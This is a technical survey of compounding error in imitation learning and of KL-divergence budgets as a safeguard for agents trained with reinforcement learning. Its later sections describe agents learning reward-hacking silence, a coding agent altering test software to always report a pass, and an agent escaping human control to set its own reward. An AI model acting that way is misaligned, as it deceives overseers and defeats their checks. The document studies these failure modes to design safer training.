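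Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version of the argument that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose the learner has a 1% chance of an error at each step while it is on course, and never recovers after an error. In a task of T steps, the first error comes at step t with probability 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, and the learner is then off course for that step and every later one, T − t + 1 steps in all. Multiplying that number of steps by its probability and summing over t gives the expected number of steps spent off course. The last column of the table assumes instead that the learner is back on course at the step after an error.

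| Steps in the run | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, recovery in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1,901 | 20 |

If the agent cannot recover from errors, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by about 70. This agent would be on course for 90% of the steps in a 20-step test, but only 5% of the steps in a 2,000-step job. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since the agent would lose only about 197 steps in total across a hundred separate 20-step jobs.

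If recovery takes one step, the loss is 1% of the run at any length. If recovery takes ten steps, the agent spends about 9% of a long run off course, again regardless of T. Faster recovery reduces the loss, but any fixed limit on recovery time is enough to remove the growth with T squared.

No bound that grows more slowly than T² × e holds for every task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. If the program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items when the program has to use its own previous prediction instead.

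### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and colleagues proposed to collect the missing examples by letting the learner go wrong during training. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the recorded actions.
2. The learner does the task itself.
3. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
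4. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data, and the learner retrains on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the version that does best in validation.

In the early rounds the expert can also take over some of the steps, because a poor learner reaches situations that a better one never would. For the coding agent, a programmer would look at the half-finished merge and write down what to do next. The next version of the agent would then have at least one example of how to recover from that situation.

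After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, DAgger produces a learner whose error rate in the situations it reaches itself is close to the lowest any available policy could have achieved on the collected data. If e is now the learner's error rate in those situations, its extra cost is at most u × T × e, where u is the largest extra cost of a single wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterward.

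A task is recoverable if u stays small as T grows. If the expert never needs more than the equivalent of three steps to undo a wrong action, u is 3, and errors at a 1% rate lose at most 3 steps in a run of 100 and 60 in a run of 2,000. If one action can ruin everything that follows, u is about T and the bound goes back to T² × e. A programmer can revert a bad edit in a folder under version control in a step or two, but can't recover a production database that was deleted with no backup.

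Recoverability depends on what the expert could do, but a learner trained by behavior cloning may not know how to do it. Such a learner can stay lost for the rest of a run even when the expert could get back in one step. DAgger teaches the learner to recover, but the expert has to label each step the learner takes. A 2,000-step run needs 2,000 labels, many for situations the expert would never have got into.

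### How many demonstrations a long run needs

The bounds so far take the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues instead fixed the number of demonstrations, N, and considered tasks with |S| possible situations, where the right action may differ from step to step. They proved that for every learner there is such a task in which its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least on the order of |S| × T²/N. This holds even if the expert is deterministic, and even if the learner can act for N runs and ask the expert what to do in every situation it reaches.

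The reason is that some situations will not come up in any of the N runs. The learner then has no data on what the expert would do there or what its own actions would lead to, and in the worst case a wrong action ruins the rest of the run. Behavior cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, meaning it always acts the same way in the same situation. So DAgger has no advantage in the worst case. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because u can be as large as T. To keep the total loss constant as T rises from 20 to 2,000, developers would need 10,000 times as many demonstrations.

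A learner that knows in advance what every action leads to can do better, and Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose loss grows as T^1.5. They also point out that behavior cloning needs only one demonstration to perfectly solve the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that the T² bound is tight. The example therefore shows how much loss an error rate of e can cause, but not that a learner with good data would have that error rate.

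Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, built on this distinction and found conditions under which the horizon drops out. They study behavior cloning with log loss, which penalizes the learner by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, summed over every step of every demonstration. Language models use the same loss when they learn to predict text. The result needs three further conditions:

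- The expert is realizable, meaning that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert's behavior exactly.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, so that a longer run does not mean more to learn.
- The total reward for a run lies between 0 and some fixed R, however long the run is.

For a deterministic expert, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

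8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from. T appears nowhere. With a million candidates, R = 1 and 95% confidence, 1,400 demonstrations bring the shortfall down to 0.1, whether each demonstration has 20 steps or 2,000. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so the figure of 1,400 has no practical meaning, but what matters here is that it does not change with T.

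The older analysis combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose the learner still errs at one step in 1,000 on average after training. If these errors were spread evenly, most 2,000-step runs would contain at least one. But then most of the demonstrations would also contain a step that the learner gets wrong, and training would have corrected it. The errors that survive training mostly occur in kinds of run so rare that the demonstrations missed them. The learner may be wrong at every step of such a run, which raises its average error rate, but it makes no errors in most other runs. Foster and colleagues therefore measure the probability of any disagreement during a run, not the average number of disagreements per step. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement.

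If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger in recoverable tasks. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, interactive or not, can improve on this for every set of candidate policies, even when u is 1. Rajaraman and colleagues get T² because the policies in their setting don't share parameters across steps. The right action at step 500 may be unrelated to the right action at step 499, so the amount to learn also grows with T.

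Interaction can still help for other reasons. In one of Foster and colleagues' constructions, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that interacts with the expert can learn just the correction, while one limited to demonstrations has to learn to reproduce the first action.

### Where the horizon comes back

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on tasks whose length they could vary. In Walker2d, the task is to make a stick figure walk by controlling its joints. In Beamrider, an Atari game, the player shoots down enemies. For each of several horizons between 50 and 500 steps, they recorded an expert network, trained a fresh network of the same design to imitate it, and scaled the rewards so that the total did not depend on the horizon. The learner's shortfall was about the same at every horizon in Walker2d and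 shrank slightly as runs got longer in Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suspect that longer runs helped because they contain more examples.

Both tasks are repetitive, since walking for 500 steps takes no more skill than walking for 50. The result was worse in a language task where longer runs were also harder. A small version of the language model GPT-2 had to close a series of open brackets in the right order by imitating an expert model of the same design, and T was the number of symbols needed. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the shortfall grew with T. It also grew, but less, in a driving game where a car dodges obstacles.

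Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which must be a more complex network when the sequences are longer. As evidence, they show that the expert network's weights grew larger with T, strongly for the brackets and only a little for the car. That fits their theory, in which the loss can grow if there is more to learn. It also limits what the theory guarantees for agents, because a 2,000-step programming job is rarely a 20-step job repeated a hundred times.

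The guarantee also weakens if the expert is stochastic, meaning it may act differently in the same situation. The shortfall then shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The shortfall still doesn't depend on T if the total reward is bounded. But if each step can earn up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total shortfall grows with T squared, and Foster and colleagues prove that interacting with the expert cannot avoid this in general. The number grows only in proportion to T under a stricter kind of recoverability, in which no single action can raise or lower the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount.

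Realizability matters even more. If the best available policy still disagrees with the expert at a small fraction of steps, behavior cloning that counts disagreements can lose R × T times that fraction, so the loss can again grow with the horizon. Log loss keeps its guarantee only if the best available policy is close to the expert over whole runs, which is a stronger condition than being close at each step. By the chain rule, small misfits at each step can add up to a large misfit over a run, so a learner that meets this condition at 20 steps may not meet it at 2,000.

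The usual way of training language models has the same problem. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Rohatgi and colleagues that, when no available policy matches the expert, standard next-token training can do worse than the best available policy by a factor that grows in proportion to T. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner that cannot match the expert needs to interact with its environment, because it will have to make some mistakes and demonstrations alone do not show which ones do little harm. The paper's example is a robot that cannot see or move the way its human demonstrator does.

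### Exponential growth with continuous actions

All of these results assume that the learner can match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is possible when actions come from a finite list. But a robot that sets the angle of a joint will always be slightly off, and the size of the deviation matters as well as how often it occurs. A one-millimeter deviation that grows by 5% at each step is still under 3 millimeters after 20 steps, but it reaches 13 centimeters after 100 and 17 meters after 200.

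*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that compounding error can be unavoidable even in tasks that look safe. In the systems it considers, the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the expert is in control. Yet for some tasks of this kind, whatever the training algorithm, every smooth, deterministic learner has an error in use that is exponentially larger in T than its error on the expert's demonstrations. The same is true of a learner that adds random noise to its actions, if the noise does not depend on the situation.

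The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to distinguish the systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that fits the demonstrations therefore destabilizes one of the systems, and small errors there compound. In a simulation of such a task, a learner trained by ordinary behavior cloning started out closer to the expert than random actions did but ended up much farther away.

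A learner can avoid this result if its policy is not smooth, if it uses memory, or if its randomness varies strongly with the situation. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent the problem. But if the system is unstable, every method that learns only from the expert's normal demonstrations has some task on which its error grows exponentially.

Robotics engineers had already found a partial remedy called action chunking, in which the learner predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before it looks at the situation again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable when left alone. The learner's frequent corrections amplified the errors, and during a chunk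 the system has time to damp them.

For systems that are stable only under the expert's control, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings include how the expert gets back on course. In a simulated running task, this worked about as well as more elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly. The learner may therefore be able to see the recoveries it needs without DAgger.

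*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much of chunking's success in practice comes from reducing compounding error. It argues that chunking mainly helps robots imitate experts who rely on memory. Most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames. A human demonstrator who pauses before inserting a part knows how long the pause has lasted, but the robot can't tell from two frames and may pause forever. If it commits to a chunk of actions, it gets past the pause.

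In one experiment, researchers trained policies on four simulated tasks and varied how many actions the robot carried out between observations, from 1 to 15. For policies trained on human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. For those trained on a scripted expert that used only what the robot could see, one action at a time worked best in all four tasks. When the researchers added pauses and hidden plans to the script for one task, table assembly, an intermediate number worked best again.

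On the same table task, they also tried two standard remedies for compounding error. Increasing demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 made the best chunk length only slightly shorter. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 40 expert corrections, had no noticeable effect on the best length when the expert had memory and a slight effect when it did not. Compounding error did matter with only 100 demonstrations, when even the robot imitating the memoryless expert did best with chunks of four.

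Giving the robot a longer memory worked better than long chunks. When trained on 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with memory, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. This is good evidence that chunking compensates for missing memory, but weaker evidence that compounding error is unimportant, because Zeng and colleagues mainly measured which chunk length worked best and tested the treatments on one task. Zhang and colleagues had found that long chunks still helped on another task with a memoryless expert. Zeng and colleagues suggest the cause was a small dataset or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time.

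### Language agents that imitate a teacher

Developers often train a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student does the task and the teacher evaluates each token the student wrote, so training covers the situations the student reaches. This method resembles DAgger, except that the teacher usually gives probabilities for the student's tokens instead of choosing its own action.

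Experiments on tasks with many turns suggest that this does not remove compounding error. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained students from the Qwen family on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Two small students, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, moved farther from the teacher as training went on, and their success rate fell to almost zero. Larger students did learn, and their total divergence from the teacher over a run fell from around 1,000 to around 60 during training. But the divergence at each turn still rose steadily as the run went on.

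Wang and colleagues suggest that the student's errors take it into situations the teacher rarely sees, where the teacher's evaluations become unreliable and it may be a poor guide to recovery. The measurements could have other explanations, such as later turns being harder to imitate, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a failing student from an uncertain teacher. To reduce these errors, they started with short stretches of a task and lengthened them during training. In one version, the student first practices only the opening turns. In another, the teacher plays most of the task and the student finishes it, taking over earlier as training proceeds. Across three sets of tasks, this improved success rates by up to 18 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

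Two later papers reached similar conclusions. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the teacher assigned steadily lower probability to the student's text as a run went on, and that longer training did not fix this. Its method has the teacher take some of the turns early in training, then gradually phases the teacher out. *TurnOPD* (2026) adjusts how far into a task the student practices, and gradually shifts the training signal to weight turns more equally, regardless of how many tokens each contains.

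In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of DAgger itself on language agents. They trained student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher's share of turns fell during training. Regardless of which one acted, the teacher supplied the action it would have taken, and the student learned to predict it.

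On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, the DAgger students solved 27.3% and 29.8%, while those trained by on-policy distillation solved 23.4% and 26.2%. Behavior cloning on the teacher's successful runs did worse than both methods. On 100 held-out problems from the training collection, the DAgger students solved one and three more than those trained by on-policy distillation, differences that could easily be due to chance.

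These results fit the theory of Ross and colleagues, but they come from small student models and mainly measure whether the agent finished the task. An agent can solve more problems without staying closer to its teacher. In some of Wang and colleagues' tests, students succeeded on tasks where the teacher had failed. That is welcome in a household game, but it means a high success rate doesn't prove that a student imitates its teacher faithfully.

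Liu and colleagues supply some of the missing theory for distillation. Their measure is KL(student || teacher) over whole runs, the same direction as KL(agent || reference). They prove that, with N runs of training data, a suitable algorithm achieves

KL ≤ C₁ × (KL of the best available student) + C₂ × ln(|Π|/δ)/N

with probability at least 1 − δ. As in Foster and colleagues' result, T does not appear. But C₁ and C₂ are both proportional to a number B, which limits how much the student's divergence varies from run to run. Liu and colleagues point out that B may itself grow with the horizon. If the divergence never exceeds 0.01 nats at any step, for example, their general formula puts B at 1 for a 20-step run and at 20 for a 2,000-step run. The first term can hide the horizon a second time, because the best student's divergence is also a sum over steps.

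Liu and colleagues also show that the usual training objectives, including those based on DAgger, can choose the wrong student. Their counterexample has two steps and two candidate students. The bad candidate often reaches a situation that the good one almost never reaches and would handle badly. If the bad candidate generates the training runs, the good one looks worse on them, and training never switches to it. Their corrected algorithm gives less weight to situations that the candidate under evaluation would rarely reach. They also prove that runs generated by the teacher can be enough for the best possible guarantee, without any from the student.

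### Which assumptions language agents meet

Language agents meet some of these assumptions easily. They use the same parameters at every step, and the imitation stages of their training use log loss. They also choose tokens from a finite list, so they can match an expert's action exactly. The exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found therefore does not carry over directly, and they themselves compare it with language models, where compounding error grows at most polynomially with T. But reinforcement learning after the imitation stages replaces log loss with a different objective, and the imitation bounds do not cover an agent whose behavior has moved away from that of its demonstrators.

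Whether total reward is bounded depends on what the developers want to guarantee. If they check only whether the agent ever edited outside the billing folder, each run has one yes-or-no answer, so R is 1 at any length. The number of outside edits can grow with T. Recoverability can also vary within a single job. The coding agent can revert its edits and rerun its tests, but it cannot take back an email to a customer, and the worst available action, not the typical one, determines u.

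The expert is almost never deterministic. Two programmers will fix the same bug differently, and one language model will fix it differently on two attempts. The slower rate for stochastic experts therefore applies, and the T squared dependence returns if rewards accumulate at every step and single actions can have large effects.

Realizability is the most doubtful assumption about the learner. A small student cannot reproduce everything a larger teacher does. A large model has more capacity, but its record omits some of what human programmers act on, such as a conversation with a colleague or a memory of last year's outage. A language agent has a much longer memory than Zeng and colleagues' two-frame robots, but it has the same difficulty with information missing from its record. An imitator that [asks for help](#) when it is unsure would handle some of these cases.

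Every guarantee that does not depend on the horizon T assumes demonstrations as long as the runs the learner will face. Foster and colleagues trained a new learner for each horizon and tested it at that horizon. Their theorem means that 1,400 demonstrations of 2,000 steps can teach a 2,000-step task as well as 1,400 demonstrations of 20 steps teach a 20-step task. It does not cover an agent that learned from 20-step demonstrations and then has to choose its 1,500th action.

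## How an optimizer spends a fixed deviation budget

An imitator trained on 20-step demonstrations may make poor predictions by its 1,500th action. If reinforcement learning then trains the agent for reward, it can learn to seek out and exploit the situations where those predictions are poor. A whole-run budget may not prevent this, even though it holds the total KL divergence from the imitator to, say, 20 nats whether the run has 20 steps or 2,000. Cohen and colleagues show that an optimizer can spend most of a fixed budget on one change of behavior and then keep up the new behavior for the rest of the run with almost no further KL divergence.

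### The price of an action that no demonstrator takes

The argument starts from the earlier billing-folder example, where the imitator gave edits outside the folder a 0.5% probability although the programmers never made them. An agent could match that imitator exactly and still be infinitely far from the programmers.

An agent that copies the imitator makes an outside edit once in 200 steps. If outside edits earn more reward, an optimizer can instead make one with certainty, which uses ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats, of its deviation budget. At that rate, a budget of 20 nats allows three such edits, which might be tolerable in a 2,000-step job. But later edits use less of the budget, because the imitator predicts each action from the record so far, and once the record contains several outside edits, it assigns a much higher probability to another.

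### Paying once for a permanent change

Suppose an imitator of human teachers has only two hypotheses. The main one is that the teacher stays silent on 10% of turns, at random. The other, which starts with a weight of one in a thousand, is that the teacher never speaks. The table shows how much of its deviation budget an agent uses by staying silent on every turn. The imitator updates its weights by Bayes' rule after each silent turn, so the next one uses less of the budget.

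| Silent turn | Imitator's probability of silence | Cost (nats) | Total so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 2.22 | 4.51 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 1.70 | 6.22 |
| 4 | 55.0% | 0.60 | 6.81 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 0.09 | 6.90 |
| 6 | 99.1% | 0.01 | 6.91 |

The total never exceeds ln(1,000), or 6.91 nats, even if the agent stays silent for 2,000 turns. In general, if an imitator gives weight w to some policy, an agent that follows that policy forever deviates from the imitator by at most ln(1/w) nats in total, because the imitator's probability for any run is at least w times the run's probability under the policy.

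A penalty has the same weakness if reward accumulates at every turn. Suppose a silent turn earns 0.1 more reward than a spoken one, and the penalty is 1 per nat of divergence. The optimal policy under this penalty goes permanently silent in about 0.6% of 20-turn runs, about half of 77-turn runs, and practically all 2,000-turn runs. The penalty for switching to silence is the same at each length, but the reward gained grows with the number of turns. A developer who tuned the penalty on 20-turn conversations would see almost no permanent silence and conclude that the penalty was strong enough.

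### After an unprecedented event

An imitator with only two hypotheses is contrived, but Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for an imitator that considers every policy a computer program could express. This imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator then reweights the programs by how well they predict the demonstrator's actions.

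The theorem applies when an event E happens for the first time in the agent's record. Take any utility function U, such as total reward, and any target v below the best expected value the agent could achieve from there. Some policy π then has an expected value above v and satisfies

KL(π || ξ) ≤ ln 2 × [K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d]

Here ξ is the imitator, h is the record so far, and ξ(h) is the probability the imitator assigned to that record. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something or, in the case of an event, recognizes it. The constant d covers the code for planning ahead. The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound, but the proof supports the tighter bound used here. The third term is hard to interpret, though v can be chosen, within limits, to make the product a simple number.

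Call the sum in brackets Δ. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers as a model of the demonstrator. Write a twin that behaves identically until E occurs, and from then on searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it.
2. The twin is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until E occurs, the two programs make identical predictions. No demonstration from that period can change the ratio of their weights.
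4. Every program has such a twin, so when E occurs the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. An agent that follows the twins' policy from then on therefore pays at most Δ × ln 2 nats, just as the silent teacher paid at most ln(1,000).

Whether this matters depends on what a nearly optimal policy would do. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the most reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward to the maximum. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might score highest by altering the test software so that it always reports a pass. In both cases the designers added the constraint to rule out the highest-scoring behavior, but the theorem shows that this behavior may fit within the budget even if no demonstrator would ever behave that way.

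The length of the run does not appear in the bound. A program that plans for a fixed horizon may have to state it, but writing the number 2,000 takes only about 11 bits. The agent can also imitate the demonstrator, which uses none of the budget, until a suitable event occurs, and then use the whole budget at once. A long run offers more such events, and they can be very ordinary. In one of the paper's proofs, the event is that the record has reached a certain length. By the same logic, if every demonstration ended by step 20, no amount of that data could distinguish a programmer who carries on normally at step 21 from one who starts tampering with the tests there. An idealized imitator would favor the normal programmer, because that program is shorter, but it could not exclude the other.

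How large Δ would be for a real agent is unclear. If it were 1,000 bits, the switch would add up to 693 nats of divergence, far more than a 20-nat budget allows, so the theorem would not show that such a budget fails. But a 2,000-step job at 500 tokens per step has a million tokens, so 693 nats averages only 0.0007 nats per token. A developer who monitored the average divergence per token would probably regard that as negligible.

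The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists, and a training algorithm still has to find it. No real language model performs Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs, but they acknowledge that results about the ideal method may not apply to neural networks.

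### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound either. More demonstrations make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but they affect how much deviation the switch requires only by leaving fewer simple events that are absent from the data. Once the data includes a failed nightly build, for example, the agent needs a more unusual event as its cue, and K(E) rises.

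Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm. Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event still to come, such as reaching step 10^100.

That example also shows a weakness in the result, which is that the simple event can lie at any point in the future. No agent will reach step 10^100, and the proposition doesn't guarantee a simple new event within a 2,000-step job. The practical argument relies more on experience. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but keep encountering road conditions that the data doesn't cover.

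### Other measures of distance

Total variation does worse even with a perfectly trustworthy reference, because moving 10% of the probability to a new behavior uses only 0.1 of total variation, however unlikely that behavior was before. An agent with a whole-run cap of 0.1 could therefore delete the production database in 10% of runs, even if the reference never would.

A stricter alternative to KL is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the reference's, rather than the logarithm of that ratio, and subtracts 1. Permanent silence in the earlier example would have a χ² divergence of 999, compared with 6.91 nats of KL. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Huang and colleagues proved that χ² regularization gives guarantees that KL regularization cannot. However, the divergence from a switch is still finite and does not increase with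 the length of the run. Any measure that compares the agent only with the imitator will also miss the difference between the imitator and the person.

### The silent teacher experiment

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. The untuned model played a student in a written conversation, and the agent played the teacher. After each student reply, a small language model scored how positive it was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. The reference policy was Mixtral.

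The researchers built the budget into the agent's design. At each token, the agent chose what fraction of its remaining KL budget to spend, and the software then adjusted the agent's probabilities to match. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents learned that silence earned reward. When the teacher said nothing, the student tended to say nothing back, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty turns use very few tokens, so many of them fit into one conversation. The agents with 20 nats spent much of their budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. These agents also spent part of their budget once to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for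 more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or make silence reliable, but the agents with that budget spent almost all of it trying.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was farther from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts.

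For each pair of conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, judged which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table shows how often the more heavily optimized agent won. The 95% margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against untuned Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against untuned Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
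| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though a lower average might suggest behavior closer to the reference. The divergence needed for the switch still occurred near the start, and more of the conversation came after it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

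This experiment is good evidence that a fixed budget can be enough for a lasting change in behavior, but weak evidence about agents that work for days, because it only doubled the length of one kind of conversation. Silence is a simple behavior for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the result doesn't support the theorem's assumption that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. No one appears to have published a replication with a newer model or on a tool-using task.

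In the earlier experiments with a weaker and a stronger judge, a KL penalty also did little to stop a model from exploiting the weaker judge's mistakes. *Goodhart in the Planner* cites work by Gao and colleagues, who measured how true quality falls as a policy optimized against a learned reward moves away from its reference. These experiments did not vary run length, so they support the claim that small divergences can be harmful, but not the claim about switching costs.

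In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. The reader suggested measuring KL at several scales, so that a conversation would have to look normal in summary as well as token by token. That might catch a teacher who never speaks, since the silence would show up in a summary. No one in the discussion tested the idea.

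Once developers know about an exploit, they may not need a better distance measure to prevent it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than regularization can. In the experiment, a minimum reply length would have blocked silence. But developers have to notice the exploit first. *MONA* (2025) similarly notes that the right strength for a KL penalty is hard to judge if overseers can't detect reward hacking, meaning behavior that earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. Overseers can't detect it in a 20-step test if the agent waits until step 1,500 to switch.

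### Trusting only what every plausible model allows

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference. Their theorem works because an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models of the demonstrator, so one model with little weight can make a strange action possible. The cautious imitator described earlier instead gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the models it consults. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) shows how to choose those models and what to do with the leftover probability.

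The method ranks the models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. Suppose the coding agent has three models of its programmers:

| Model | Weight | Edits inside the folder | Edits outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 99% | 1% |
| B | 39% | 90% | 10% |
| C | 1% | 100% | never |

With α = 0.001, the method keeps all three models. Their lowest estimates are 90% for an inside edit and zero for an outside one, so the imitator makes an inside edit 90% of the time and asks a programmer what to do the other 10%. With α = 0.02, the method drops model C, and the imitator makes outside edits 1% of the time. If model C was correct, dropping it removes the protection.

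As long as the correct model stays in the set, the minimum never exceeds the demonstrator's true probability for any action, so an agent's KL divergence from the cautious imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Keeping the agent within 20 nats of the imitator therefore also keeps it within 20 nats of the demonstrator, and giving any probability to an action the demonstrator would never take makes the divergence infinite. The twins in the earlier proof no longer help the optimizer, because adding a model to the set can never raise the minimum. If an unprecedented event makes the models disagree, the imitator asks for help.

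The correct model stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. A small α makes this likely but leads to more questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step has a finite expected value over an infinite run, so the expected number of questions in the first t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3). They prove a bound with the same exponent for the total KL divergence between the imitator and the demonstrator, given that the correct model stays in the set. Going from 20 steps to 2,000 multiplies this bound by about 22, while the bound under a fixed limit per step would grow by a factor of 100.

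However, the constants in these bounds are enormous. With two possible actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the bound on KL at 2,000 steps is about 3.3 million nats, and the imitator could ask a question at every step for trillions of steps without exceeding the bound on questions. The theorem shows how the divergence grows in the long run, but its bounds are too loose to give useful assurance for any particular job.

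The method did far better in a toy simulation. An imitator had to learn how a travel agent chose restaurants for three clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,000 called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. However, the true model was one of the half million, and the simulation chose each client's requests at random, so the imitator's actions could not lead it into unfamiliar situations.

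Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models, which no one knows how to compute at a realistic size. They hesitate to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a practical procedure of this kind. It draws an output from one of several models at random. In its strictest setting, it accepts the output with probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that output, divided by the average probability the models give it. If it accepts nothing after a fixed number of rounds, it abstains. A single model can block an output by giving it zero probability, but models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

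Caution can also be built into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, and the policy it trained on that reward did better without a KL penalty than with one. Without the penalty, the policy can move away from the reference where the reward model supports it, but nothing directly limits how far.

Staying near a demonstrator also limits what an agent can achieve. One commenter on LessWrong objected that this works only until someone wants an AI to do something its demonstrators couldn't. Another thought that rewards extend to new situations better than behavior does, because a person can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to approve each strange step toward it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. Because a budget permits some improvement on the demonstrator, they expect their approach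 to allow "decently-superhuman performance", but not the best possible performance.

### Asking for help over a long run

The cautious imitator needs someone to answer its questions, and no one may be available when an agent works overnight. The result that questions become rare also assumes that the imitator acts alone. An optimizer that steers toward unusual situations might have to ask more often.

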